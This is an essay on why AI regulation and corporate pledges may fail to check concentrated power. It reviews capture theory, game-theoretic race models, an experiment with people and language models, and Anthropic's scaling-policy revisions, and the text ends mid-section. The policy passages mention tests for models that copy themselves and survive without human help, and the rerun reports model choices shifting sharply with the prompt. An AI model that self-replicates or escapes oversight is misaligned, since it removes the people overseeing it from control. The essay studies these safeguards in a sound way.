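# Limits of AI Regulation and Corporate Restraint as Answers to Concentrated Power

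## Concentrated power, the two usual responses, and the objections to them

In debates over artificial intelligence (AI), concentration of power means that a few companies, officials or states gain economic, political or coercive control that others cannot check. Economic control covers what other people need in order to work and trade: data centres, models, jobs and income. Political control covers laws, elections and appointments, and coercive control covers police, armies and surveillance. Having one form often helps the holder gain another, but not always. A company may dominate a market without commanding any police, and a government with a large army may rent its computing from that company. The test of concentration is whether competitors, courts, voters, workers or other states can still refuse the holder of power, replace it or punish it, not how large the holder is.

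*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) divides power more finely, into economic, epistemic (control over knowledge), narrative (control over public stories), authoritative and physical power. It also treats some AI systems as holders of power in their own right, alongside people, states and enterprises.

The economic form of concentrated power is the easiest to see in AI. *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* (Sarah Myers West, 2024) describes a handful of firms that control the cloud infrastructure, data and labour needed to build AI at scale. By her account, the same firms have steered AI research for over a decade because they influence careers, conference prestige and what counts as the leading edge. The push towards larger systems raises demand for resources that only those firms can provide. A barrier like this, which protects an established company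 from new competitors, is called a moat. It matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time.

### Regulation, voluntary restraint and structural measures

Governments have mostly responded to concentrated power with regulation, meaning binding public rules on what developers may do, backed by penalties. Companies have mostly responded with voluntary restraint, meaning limits that a company sets for itself and can change without breaking a law. Companies usually set these limits in a safety framework, a published policy on which tests and safeguards their models need before training or release. Structural measures instead change who owns, controls, pays for or profits from AI, and so change what the people in charge want to do.

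For comparison, a city that fines restaurant owners for dirty kitchens is regulating them. An owner who promises to buy only free-range eggs is showing voluntary restraint, and may later go back to cheaper ones. If the diners buy the restaurant and run it as a cooperative, that is a structural measure, because the people who would eat the bad food now own any profit from serving it.

Ordinary regulation and structural measures overlap more than their definitions suggest. Most structural measures require a law, and a fine that is large and likely enough also changes what an owner wants to do. The difference is that ordinary regulation leaves the reward in place and penalizes some ways of getting it, whereas a structural measure shrinks the reward or gives it to someone else.

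### Three objections

Critics of regulation and voluntary restraint make three separate arguments, which often travel together. One concerns incentives:

1. A developer gains more money, investment and influence the sooner it has the best models and the larger it grows.
2. Rules and promises restrict particular conduct along the way and leave that gain where it was.
3. People whose reward has not changed look for other routes to it. They meet the letter of the rule, move to conduct that the rule does not cover, or work to weaken it.
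4. So rules and promises may slow or redirect the growth of a developer's power, but they do not stop it.

The argument is weakest in the step from its third premise to its conclusion. Drivers still want to get home quickly after a town sets a speed limit, but most of them slow down because the police enforce the limit and the gain from breaking it is small. The argument is therefore strongest where the gain from breaking a rule is very large and breaches are hard to detect. Whether this is true of advanced AI is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one rule to the next.

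The objection from regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public, runs as follows:

1. Rules for advanced AI require technical knowledge that sits largely inside the companies.
2. Each company has far more at stake in the wording of a rule than any single citizen has, and spends accordingly.
3. Those who supply the knowledge and the effort bend the rule towards their own interest.
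4. So the rule ends up protecting the companies that it was meant to restrain.

Supporters of regulation can best reply that industry does weaken the rules, but less than critics claim. A rule that industry has weakened may still be better than no rule.

The objection from race dynamics, competition in which each developer cuts caution because it fears that a rival will get ahead, applies most directly to promises:

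1. Several developers compete, and the leader takes a disproportionate share of the gains.
2. Caution costs time and money.
3. A developer that holds back cannot make its rivals do the same.
4. So restraint moves power towards whoever restrains itself least, and a developer that foresees this will drop its restraint.

Game theorists have modelled such races. A law answers the third premise within its own territory because it binds every domestic rival at once, but the same difficulty arises between countries. The objections also conflict, since the race is a reason to want binding rules and the risk of capture is a reason to distrust them.

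### Capture, from Stigler to Carpenter and Moss

Capture has the longest history of the three. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries so often seem content with their regulation because an industry normally obtains it for itself, and the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Only the state has the power to coerce, and an industry can profit from using that power. Firms may seek subsidies, barriers against newcomers, curbs on substitute products, or fixed prices.

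Stigler thought that industries would usually prefer barriers against competitors to cash subsidies, because existing firms would have to share a subsidy with every new entrant. American oil companies, for example, had won import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although a direct subsidy would have been simpler. Stigler also cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938, and truck weight limits in Texas and Louisiana. Trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, could carry only 7,000 pounds, while trucks that served one station could carry 14,000.

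Democracies tolerate this because voters must decide on all issues at once, by electing representatives. Few have reason to study oil quotas, since each loses only a little from them, while the industry gains a great deal and can offer a party votes and resources. A politician who refuses favours to large industries makes determined opponents of them and wins the gratitude of very few voters.

Later users of Stigler's theory tend to drop two of its details. First, small firms have more weight in politics than in the market, so under the original oil quotas the smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Second, the statistical evidence was thin. Stigler tested whether larger and more urban occupations won licensing laws earlier, and conceded that the results were not robust. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J.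 Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in his article. Fifty years after the article was published, a reassessment in ProMarket, an online magazine on competition and regulation, said its main weakness was that Stigler "overclaims".

The economist Sam Peltzman held a softer version of Stigler's view. He allowed that a rule may do good on balance and still hurt competition, as Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains. American drug approval requires proof of safety and effectiveness, which large established firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was meant to make banks safer, but its compliance costs led many smaller banks to exit.

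By the 2000s economists had turned to studying how firms influence regulators. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó 2006) reviews models in which a legislature relies on an agency to oversee a firm, and the agency knows things about the firm that the legislature does not. The firm can then reward the agency for withholding that information. The review also covers revolving doors (officials who come from the industry or hope to work there), lobbying by supplying information, and coercive pressure. Dal Bó judged that there was little empirical evidence on the causes and consequences of capture.

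Carpenter and Moss (2014) try to correct this in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, which defines capture as a result or process in which regulation consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture must therefore give a refutable account of the public interest, show that policy shifted away from it, and show that the industry deliberately pushed hard enough to explain a good part of the shift. Evidence that an industry benefits is not enough to prove capture. As a cautionary example, they cite an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to keep the new Interstate Commerce Commission and make use of it. Scholars have long quoted the letter as proof of capture, though it contains only a prediction by an interested party.

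Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong. Suppose a rule has benefits B and costs K, capture destroys value C, and a policy is worth having when its net value is at least η. Without capture, the rule is worth having if B − K ≥ η. Capture is strong if it pushes the net value below the threshold, so that B − K − C < η, and weak if it does not. With benefits of 10, costs of 4 and a threshold of 1, the rule can lose up to 5 to capture and still be worth keeping. Only strong capture justifies abolishing a rule or starting again. In the volume's closing chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Carpenter and Moss suspect that strong capture is rare, and they credit existing defences such as judicial review, public comment on draft rules, press scrutiny and agencies with their own scientific expertise.

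That optimism should be discounted somewhat, because a test that demands proof of intent will miss cases, as Carpenter and Moss admit, and their evidence comes mostly from American agencies that oversee older industries. One contributor, Nolan McCarty, studied finance, which looks more like AI. He argues that in very complex fields even honest regulators rely on the industry for information, so the outcome may favour the industry without any corruption. This matters a good deal for concentration of power, because a rule can concentrate an industry that never captured it. Small banks closed after Dodd-Frank whether or not any large bank had wanted them to.

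Capture also works in two directions. In the older account, firms push for rules that keep rivals out. Moss and Carpenter think firms now more often press to weaken or prevent rules, which they call corrosive capture. Captured AI policy might therefore mean extensive licensing rules or almost no rules.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's theory mostly leaves out people who support a rule because they believe in it. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) includes them. As a government economist in the 1970s, Yandle had expected to teach regulators some economics, but he found that many already knew it and that some companies were afraid he might succeed in removing costly rules. He explains this with the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell illegal liquor, support them because their legal competitors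 close for the day.

In Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), the Baptists give politicians a respectable public reason to regulate and monitor enforcement for free, while the bootleggers help pay for the politics. The bootleggers also influence the details of the rules, since they want a ban on Sunday sales but would never back a ban on Sunday drinking. Yandle's prime example is the American Clean Air Act of 1977, which required costly scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even one that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did the producers of dirty coal, because their cleaner competitors had lost their advantage.

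A frontier developer's support for a safety rule does not show that the danger is invented, just as a bootlegger's support for a ban on alcohol does not show that the Baptists are wrong about alcohol. Yandle's argument suggests which provisions to check for signs of industry self-interest: exemptions for existing firms, stricter standards for new ones, and requirements to use a particular technology instead of reaching a particular result.

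### Who objects, and where they part

Free-market critics rely most on the capture argument. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues that legislators cannot know enough about a fast-moving technology to write good rules for it. They therefore turn for advice to dominant companies, which recommend standards modelled on their own practices. His example is California's privacy act of 2018, which legislators hurried through to head off a ballot initiative, relying in part on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. Industry drafting partly meets Carpenter and Moss's test, but a full case would also have to show that the act served the public worse than the initiative would have. Dickinson would have legislators do less and let courts apply the general law of fraud, injury and contract.

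Antimonopoly critics such as Myers West, who formerly advised the US Federal Trade Commission on AI, focus on the same few companies but give nearly the opposite advice. She argues that without coordinated public rules, companies have set a tone of self-regulation and created their own forums for writing standards. She wants stronger national enforcement together with global governance, and doubts that any single country can create enough friction alone. Her fear that companies have escaped rules is compatible with Dickinson's fear that rules will protect dominant companies from competitors, since each could be right about different laws.

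Writers on the political economy of advanced AI consider a later stage. Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" is the thesis that states and firms stop investing in people once AI, not human labour, produces their wealth. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues criticise risk-based rules, such as the European Union's, for focusing on particular uses of AI and giving less scrutiny to control of the underlying infrastructure. They propose checks and balances that also cover the AI systems themselves.

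The sharpest disagreement is over the state. Myers West sees it as the main counterweight to private power, if it can become strong enough, while Dickinson sees it as a danger of its own, because officials enforce rules selectively and mistakes become fixed in law. Stigler partly supports both views, since the state's power to coerce makes it useful against companies and also worth capturing. Evidence that companies hold too much power therefore does not show that a government would hold the same power more safely.

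### Four questions for any measure

These disputes yield four questions that apply equally to a company's pledge, a statute and a change of ownership.

1. Does the measure change what developers gain from speed and size? It does if being first or biggest pays less afterwards, or pays someone else. A penalty counts when it is large and likely enough to alter the decision.
2. Who writes, informs and enforces it? These are separate jobs, and a company that has no hand in the drafting may still supply all the facts on which the drafters rely.
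3. Does it hold when a rival does not comply? The rival may be a competitor across town, a foreign laboratory beyond the law's reach, or a company that signed the same promise and broke it.
4. Does it create a new concentration of power? An agency that licenses every model, a group of companies that agree on a common pace, or a treasury that owns the industry would each hold something that others must be able to check. A government that took over every frontier developer on its territory would end the race among them and would then hold the models, the computing power and the police.

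## The race between developers as a game, in theory and in the laboratory

The objection from race dynamics is a claim about what each developer will do, given what it expects the others to do. Game theory studies such situations mathematically. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If cutting caution is the equilibrium, developers will cut it even when they would all be better off staying cautious.

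### A race run once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early and very simple model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability one minus the winner's safety level.

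A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster, and every team scores 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model has a simple solution when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose n teams have capabilities drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and all choose the same safety level s.

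1. A team that adds a little safety makes its own victory safer. This only matters if it wins, which happens one time in n, so the gain is 1/n per unit of safety.
2. The added safety also lowers its chance of winning, by 1/μ per unit.
3. A win is worth s on average and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so each win that passes to a rival costs the team es.
4. Gain and loss balance when 1/n = es/μ, which gives s = μ/(ne). If that comes out above 1, teams take every precaution.

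With three teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1.5, the safety level is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With six teams, the safety level falls to 0.25 and the risk rises to 75%. If the three teams had half the enmity (e = 0.5), they would take every precaution. A larger μ means that skill counts for more relative to risk-taking, so the teams take more care.

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that, in general, more teams and more enmity between them can both raise the danger, especially where risk-taking matters more than skill. The danger also rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that can see a rival just behind it knows that even a little caution could lose the race.

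In this model the teams choose once and cannot respond to each other. Real developers release new AI models several times a year and watch what their rivals do, so they can punish a rival that stops being careful.

### Pacing along a rising safety threshold

Punishment is central to the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms each choose a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), which they can change at any moment. A firm's capability is its speed added up over time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutions, rises at a fixed speed g that is less than 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes the threshold, both firms face a risk that usually grows, and never falls, as it moves further above. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until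 then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β.

Under the "racing profile", both firms always develop at full speed. Under the "pacing profile", firms that are both at the threshold advance with it at speed g. A firm that is behind races to catch up. The firm ahead may race a little further, then pauses until its rival or the threshold reaches it. Firms that are level with each other but very far above the threshold keep racing, because waiting for safety would take too long.

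Whether a profile is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant disaster rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has in the model.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

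The lower cutoff compares both firms racing with both firms pacing. If both race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but each bears the hazard. The upper cutoff concerns a firm that slows down while its rival races regardless. That firm gives up all the growth from its own extra capability, (1 − g)α. Because this loss is larger, the danger has to be greater before slowing alone makes sense.

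In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical cases, α is 2, β is 1, g is one half and the discount rate is 3, which gives cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 and an effective hazard of 0.9. Firms that pace from the threshold each earn 0.40 per unit of initial profit, while firms that race earn about 0.345. Both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down. Against a rival determined to race, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 if it slows and 0.3448 if it races at once, so it races.

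The threat of future racing can solve this. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and races forever once the other stops. The threat is credible only if racing is the best reply to a rival that races, which holds as long as the disaster rate never exceeds (1 − g)α. Under that condition, Fudenberg and Koh prove that permanent pacing is possible exactly when each firm earns at least as much from joint pacing as from joint racing, at every capability level they will reach. Selfish firms can therefore restrain themselves without a government. Faster safety progress, a higher risk and greater patience all make permanent pacing easier to sustain.

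The firms in the model lose only their own profits in a disaster, so a risk counts as low when it is low compared with the profit from going faster. A danger that most citizens would refuse to accept could still be too small to make the firms pace. The threat also depends on each firm seeing what its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot observe it. In the middle range of risk, with a low enough ceiling on the disaster rate, pacing survives only if the delay is short, because a long one lets a firm build a large lead before its rival can respond.

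Information makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it helps in Fudenberg and Koh's. In a race run once, a team can use what it learns only to judge how cautious it can be and still win. Firms that keep competing can also respond to a breach, but only if they detect it.

### How much of the race comes from the prize

Neither model estimates the size of the different motives to race. Gan (2026) attempts this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* for three labs going through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates the engineering work in AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for building more capable models. Going faster is riskier because safety knowledge takes time to accumulate, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

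Gan asks how much safer an extra month must make the takeoff before a lab will accept the delay. The measure is the fall in total hazard, which is the monthly risks added together. If one rule bound all the labs and maximized their joint payoff, a fall of 0.25 percentage points would be enough. A racing lab demands 8.3 points, which has three parts:

- Discounting accounts for 0.25, because a lab would rather have its money sooner.
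- What Gan calls the hazard externality accounts for 0.50, because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds.
- The contest accounts for 7.5, because arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of a commercial prize worth half of the labs' combined final value.

The formula behind these numbers is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the advantage from each month's head start and π is the prize's share of the final value. With three labs, this is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5. A lab that is one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of the prize, compared with a third if all three are level.

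| Scenario in Gan's model | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs race, contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
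| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The contest's share of the extra risk depends on which motive is removed first. Removing the contest first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If each lab first has to count all the hazard it adds, the risk falls from 75 to 33 per cent, and the contest explains only about 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65 per cent, or 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

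These numbers are illustrative, not measured. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which produces forecasts about AI. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing on capability research. Discounting and the hazard externality could not explain such a fast race, so Gan set the strength of the contest to make up the difference. The more robust finding is that the motives multiply each other's effects. In the model, labs spend 0.33 per cent of their computing on research without the contest and 3.1 per cent without the externality, but 50 per cent with both.

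Gan also considers a rule that requires every lab to do more safety research but does not limit its speed. Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of computing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent. The labs put all their remaining computing into capability research, which cancels part of the benefit. This supports the objection from incentives, but it also shows that a rule can reduce risk considerably without changing the incentive.

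### The race in the laboratory

All three models assume players who calculate perfectly. To see what people do, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online. Of these, 340 finished and 338 entered the main analysis. Each played a company in a race against one other participant, under these rules:

1. In every round both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, and then see what the other chose.
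2. Safe moves a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps.
3. A round pays 1 unit each if both choose Safe and 2 each if both choose Unsafe. If they differ, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
4. There are at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round the game ends with a probability of 0.2, so players can expect nine rounds.
5. The player with more steps at the end wins 100 units, worth £2. Players who tie get 50 each.
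6. A winner or tied winner then risks a setback that wipes out its whole payoff. The chance is the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers varied only this maximum.

Suppose the maximum risk is 60 per cent and the game lasts nine rounds. Two players who always choose Safe tie, and each gets 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 with no risk. Two players who always choose Unsafe also tie, and each has 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 before the draw. Each has only a 40 per cent chance of keeping it, so the expected payoff is 27.2. If one player always chooses Unsafe and the other always chooses Safe, the Unsafe player wins and has 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6 before the draw, for an expected payoff of 48.6. The Safe player gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4.

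| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10 per cent, a player who must pick one action for the whole game does better with Unsafe whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, the best choice is to match the rival, and two players who trust each other do far better than two who do not.

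Players may also switch between Safe and Unsafe, and a small breach earns more than a large one. Against a rival that always chooses Safe, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds puts a player half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. If the maximum risk of a setback is 60 per cent, that player's risk is only 0.6 × 1/9, or about 7 per cent. The player's expected payoff is about 103, compared with 59 for staying Safe. Even at a maximum of 90 per cent, it would be about 99. This is why Fernández Domingos and Han find that always choosing Safe is never an equilibrium in their game once players can react to each other. Their analysis implies that, if only pay mattered, players would choose Unsafe most of the time at maximums of 10 and 60 per cent, and at 90 would turn to a cautious strategy of starting with Safe and then copying the rival.

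People's behaviour changed much less sharply than that. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time at the 10 per cent maximum and 56 per cent of the time at both the 60 and 90 per cent maximums. The researchers had predicted in advance that people would play more safely at 90 than at 60, and that their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 10 per cent group differed from the other two by a statistically significant amount, but the researchers added that group after seeing the earlier results.

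The paper's title comes from findings in analyses the researchers had not planned. The clearest of these is that people copied each other. In the simpler of their regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. In the fullest regression, when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead lowers the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis leaves out the player's first choice of the game. Among players who had themselves just chosen Unsafe, the estimate points slightly the other way. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that players copy unsafe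 choices than that lagging causes them. Even the copying is only an association, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the game.

The experiment also had no group of people who developed the same technology alone, so it cannot show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition.

### Language models play the same game

In August, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reran the two-player game with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the co-authors. *Humans Are More Diverse* compares seven models with people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano was close to people at 54 per cent, and Google's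 three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

People and models differed more in their patterns of play than in their averages. A clustering program sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns, and human games appeared in all eleven. Every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two, and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. People also reacted mainly to their opponent's last move. Among the models, only Claude Sonnet 5 clearly did the same. GPT-5-nano's choices varied mainly with its position in the race, and those of two Gemini models with the level of risk.

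Instructions changed the models' choices far more than anything in the game did. Unsafe play was between 50 and 98 percentage points higher when the researchers described a company's executive as most willing to take risks than when they described the executive as most cautious. Among human players, a person's own attitude to risk predicted almost nothing about how they played.

It is also doubtful that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a round only 22 per cent of the time, and the expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. Pham and colleagues present their results as exploratory. The rerun is a reason not to use language models in place of people when studying races, and it gives little idea of what an AI system would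 do if a company let it decide how fast to develop AI.

### What the games leave out

Participants in the experiments click one of two buttons for a bonus of a few pounds. A company has employees who may resign, customers who may leave, investors, regulators and a reputation. It makes thousands of small decisions about safety, which are rarely labelled Safe or Unsafe. Some safety work also makes a product better, whereas in these games it always slows development.

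In Gan's model, slowing down helps only because the model assumes that safety research continues during the delay. Without that research, a slower takeoff would only mean living longer with dangerous systems, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

In the laboratory game, a setback hurts only the player who caused it, and a player who loses the race keeps its earnings without any risk. In the three theoretical models, a disaster harms everybody, including firms that were careful. The experiment can therefore show how people weigh a danger to themselves against a prize, but not whether they would protect others.

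Most importantly, these games leave out whether courts, customers or voters can still check the winner after the race, which is the test of whether power has become concentrated. The games explain why restraint might collapse, but they take the size of the prize as given and end when the winner collects it.

Experts can consider more of the real situation, but they offer opinions rather than observations. In a Delphi study, panel members anonymously rate the same questions over several rounds and read each other's reasons between rounds. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025, covering 24 risks. One was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers or states that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely. The experts rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5 on average, tied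 with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest.

The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics within five years at 16.6 per cent if current practices continue, with a confidence interval of 12.0 to 21.6. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. When the experts imagined practical safeguards, only five risks stayed above 10 per cent, including power centralization but not competitive dynamics.

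The 10 per cent line is arbitrary, as Saeri and colleagues say, and small changes in their definitions could move a risk across it. The panel is also not fully independent of the research on races, since Han co-wrote the study and many of his co-authors were also panellists.

### Levers on the race

The gap between winning and losing matters in all these models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, lower enmity shrinks the gap, and in Gan's, a contest that is half as decisive cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent. Suppose that players in the laboratory game always split the 100 units equally, whoever is ahead, and that the other rules stay the same. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, one Unsafe choice against a Safe rival would earn about 56 units instead of 103, which is less than the 59 for staying Safe. At 10 per cent, the Unsafe choice would still earn more than staying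 Safe, but by less than one unit. Structural measures that share the winner's profits, such as public stakes in AI companies, are meant to narrow this gap.

Having fewer rivals also slows the race in Armstrong and colleagues' simplest case and in Gan's calibration, and Gan reports that Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. The laboratory evidence is inconclusive. In Pham and colleagues' trials with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, but the payoffs changed along with the number of players. Two labs still race in Gan's model, with a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe, so even a merger of two of the three would leave most of the danger in place, while concentrating the industry and giving the remaining labs more power.

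Information helps when it lets developers see a breach early enough to respond. Gan's model takes this to an extreme, with every lab publishing its research findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each bears all the hazard its research adds, so the labs slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, labs would publish late and keep some research private, and their findings would also reach foreign rivals.

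In theory, a penalty that makes a developer's private risk high enough makes caution the best strategy, but people in the experiment hardly behaved that way. Raising the maximum risk from 10 to 60 per cent lowered Unsafe play by about 8 percentage points, and raising it from 60 to 90 per cent had no measurable effect, even though players could see their exact risk on the screen. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure as well as change the risk each developer faces.

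A penalty that binds every developer also changes what each one expects its rivals to do, an advantage the experiment did not test. In Gan's model, when one lab adopts the slow common pace on its own, its rivals slow down only partway, and the industry gets only part of the safety it would get if the same rule bound every lab.

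## Anthropic's pledge to pause, and what became of it

If the objection from race dynamics is right, a developer will drop its restraint once it fears that its rivals will show none. A pledge by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provided an unusually clear test of this. In 2023 the company promised to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind, even if its rivals carried on. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise, citing a version of the race argument.

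### The 2023 promise

Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The company sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

- ASL-1 covers systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program.
- ASL-2 covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at this level.
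- ASL-3 covers models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. It also covers models that succeed half the time on tasks that test for early signs of an ability to copy themselves and survive without human help.
- ASL-4 and higher levels had no definition yet. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

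Each level came with safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them and states could do so only at great expense. Before releasing one, it had to have experts spend many hours trying, and failing, to get dangerous help from the model. If Anthropic could not yet meet these conditions, it would pause training or delay the release. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on British proposals for such policies, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy.

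The promise depended on noticing danger in time. Anthropic committed to testing a model every three months and whenever its "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. The company also tried to design tests that would raise the alarm at about a sixth of the dangerous level. If a model becomes dangerous at 600 units, for example, the alarm should sound at 100. A model at 99 units would pass, and its next test would come at 396 units at the latest, still below 600.

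If a test raised the alarm, Anthropic would take these steps:

1. If the safeguards for the next level were ready, it would switch them on and continue training.
2. If they were not ready, it would pause training and check whether the alarm was false.
3. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
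4. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. A footnote added that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one. The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

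The pledge was limited from the start in two ways. Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, and nobody outside the company could object. The policy also covered only catastrophes that an AI model causes directly, with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic called "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role" important but beyond the policy's scope. A company could therefore have kept every promise in the document while gaining economic or political control that nobody could check.

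### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

When Anthropic published version 2.0 in October 2024, it reviewed its own compliance and listed several lapses. It had finished its latest tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one field had not been designed to provide the sixfold buffer. The company judged that these lapses had not made its models meaningfully less safe.

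In version 2.0 Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed sixfold buffer. It also stopped treating early signs of self-copying as a reason to move to ASL-3. So the company relaxed several rules it had failed to meet. It had reasons, since teams that must test every three months have less time to test well, and nobody yet knew how to measure a sixfold buffer with confidence. An outside regulator might have accepted these reasons, but Anthropic did not have to persuade one.

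In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define each safety level before reaching the one below, because dangerous abilities do not appear in neat groups. In May 2025 it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. That month it switched on ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

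### What Anthropic dropped in 2026

With version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic ended the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the accompanying post:

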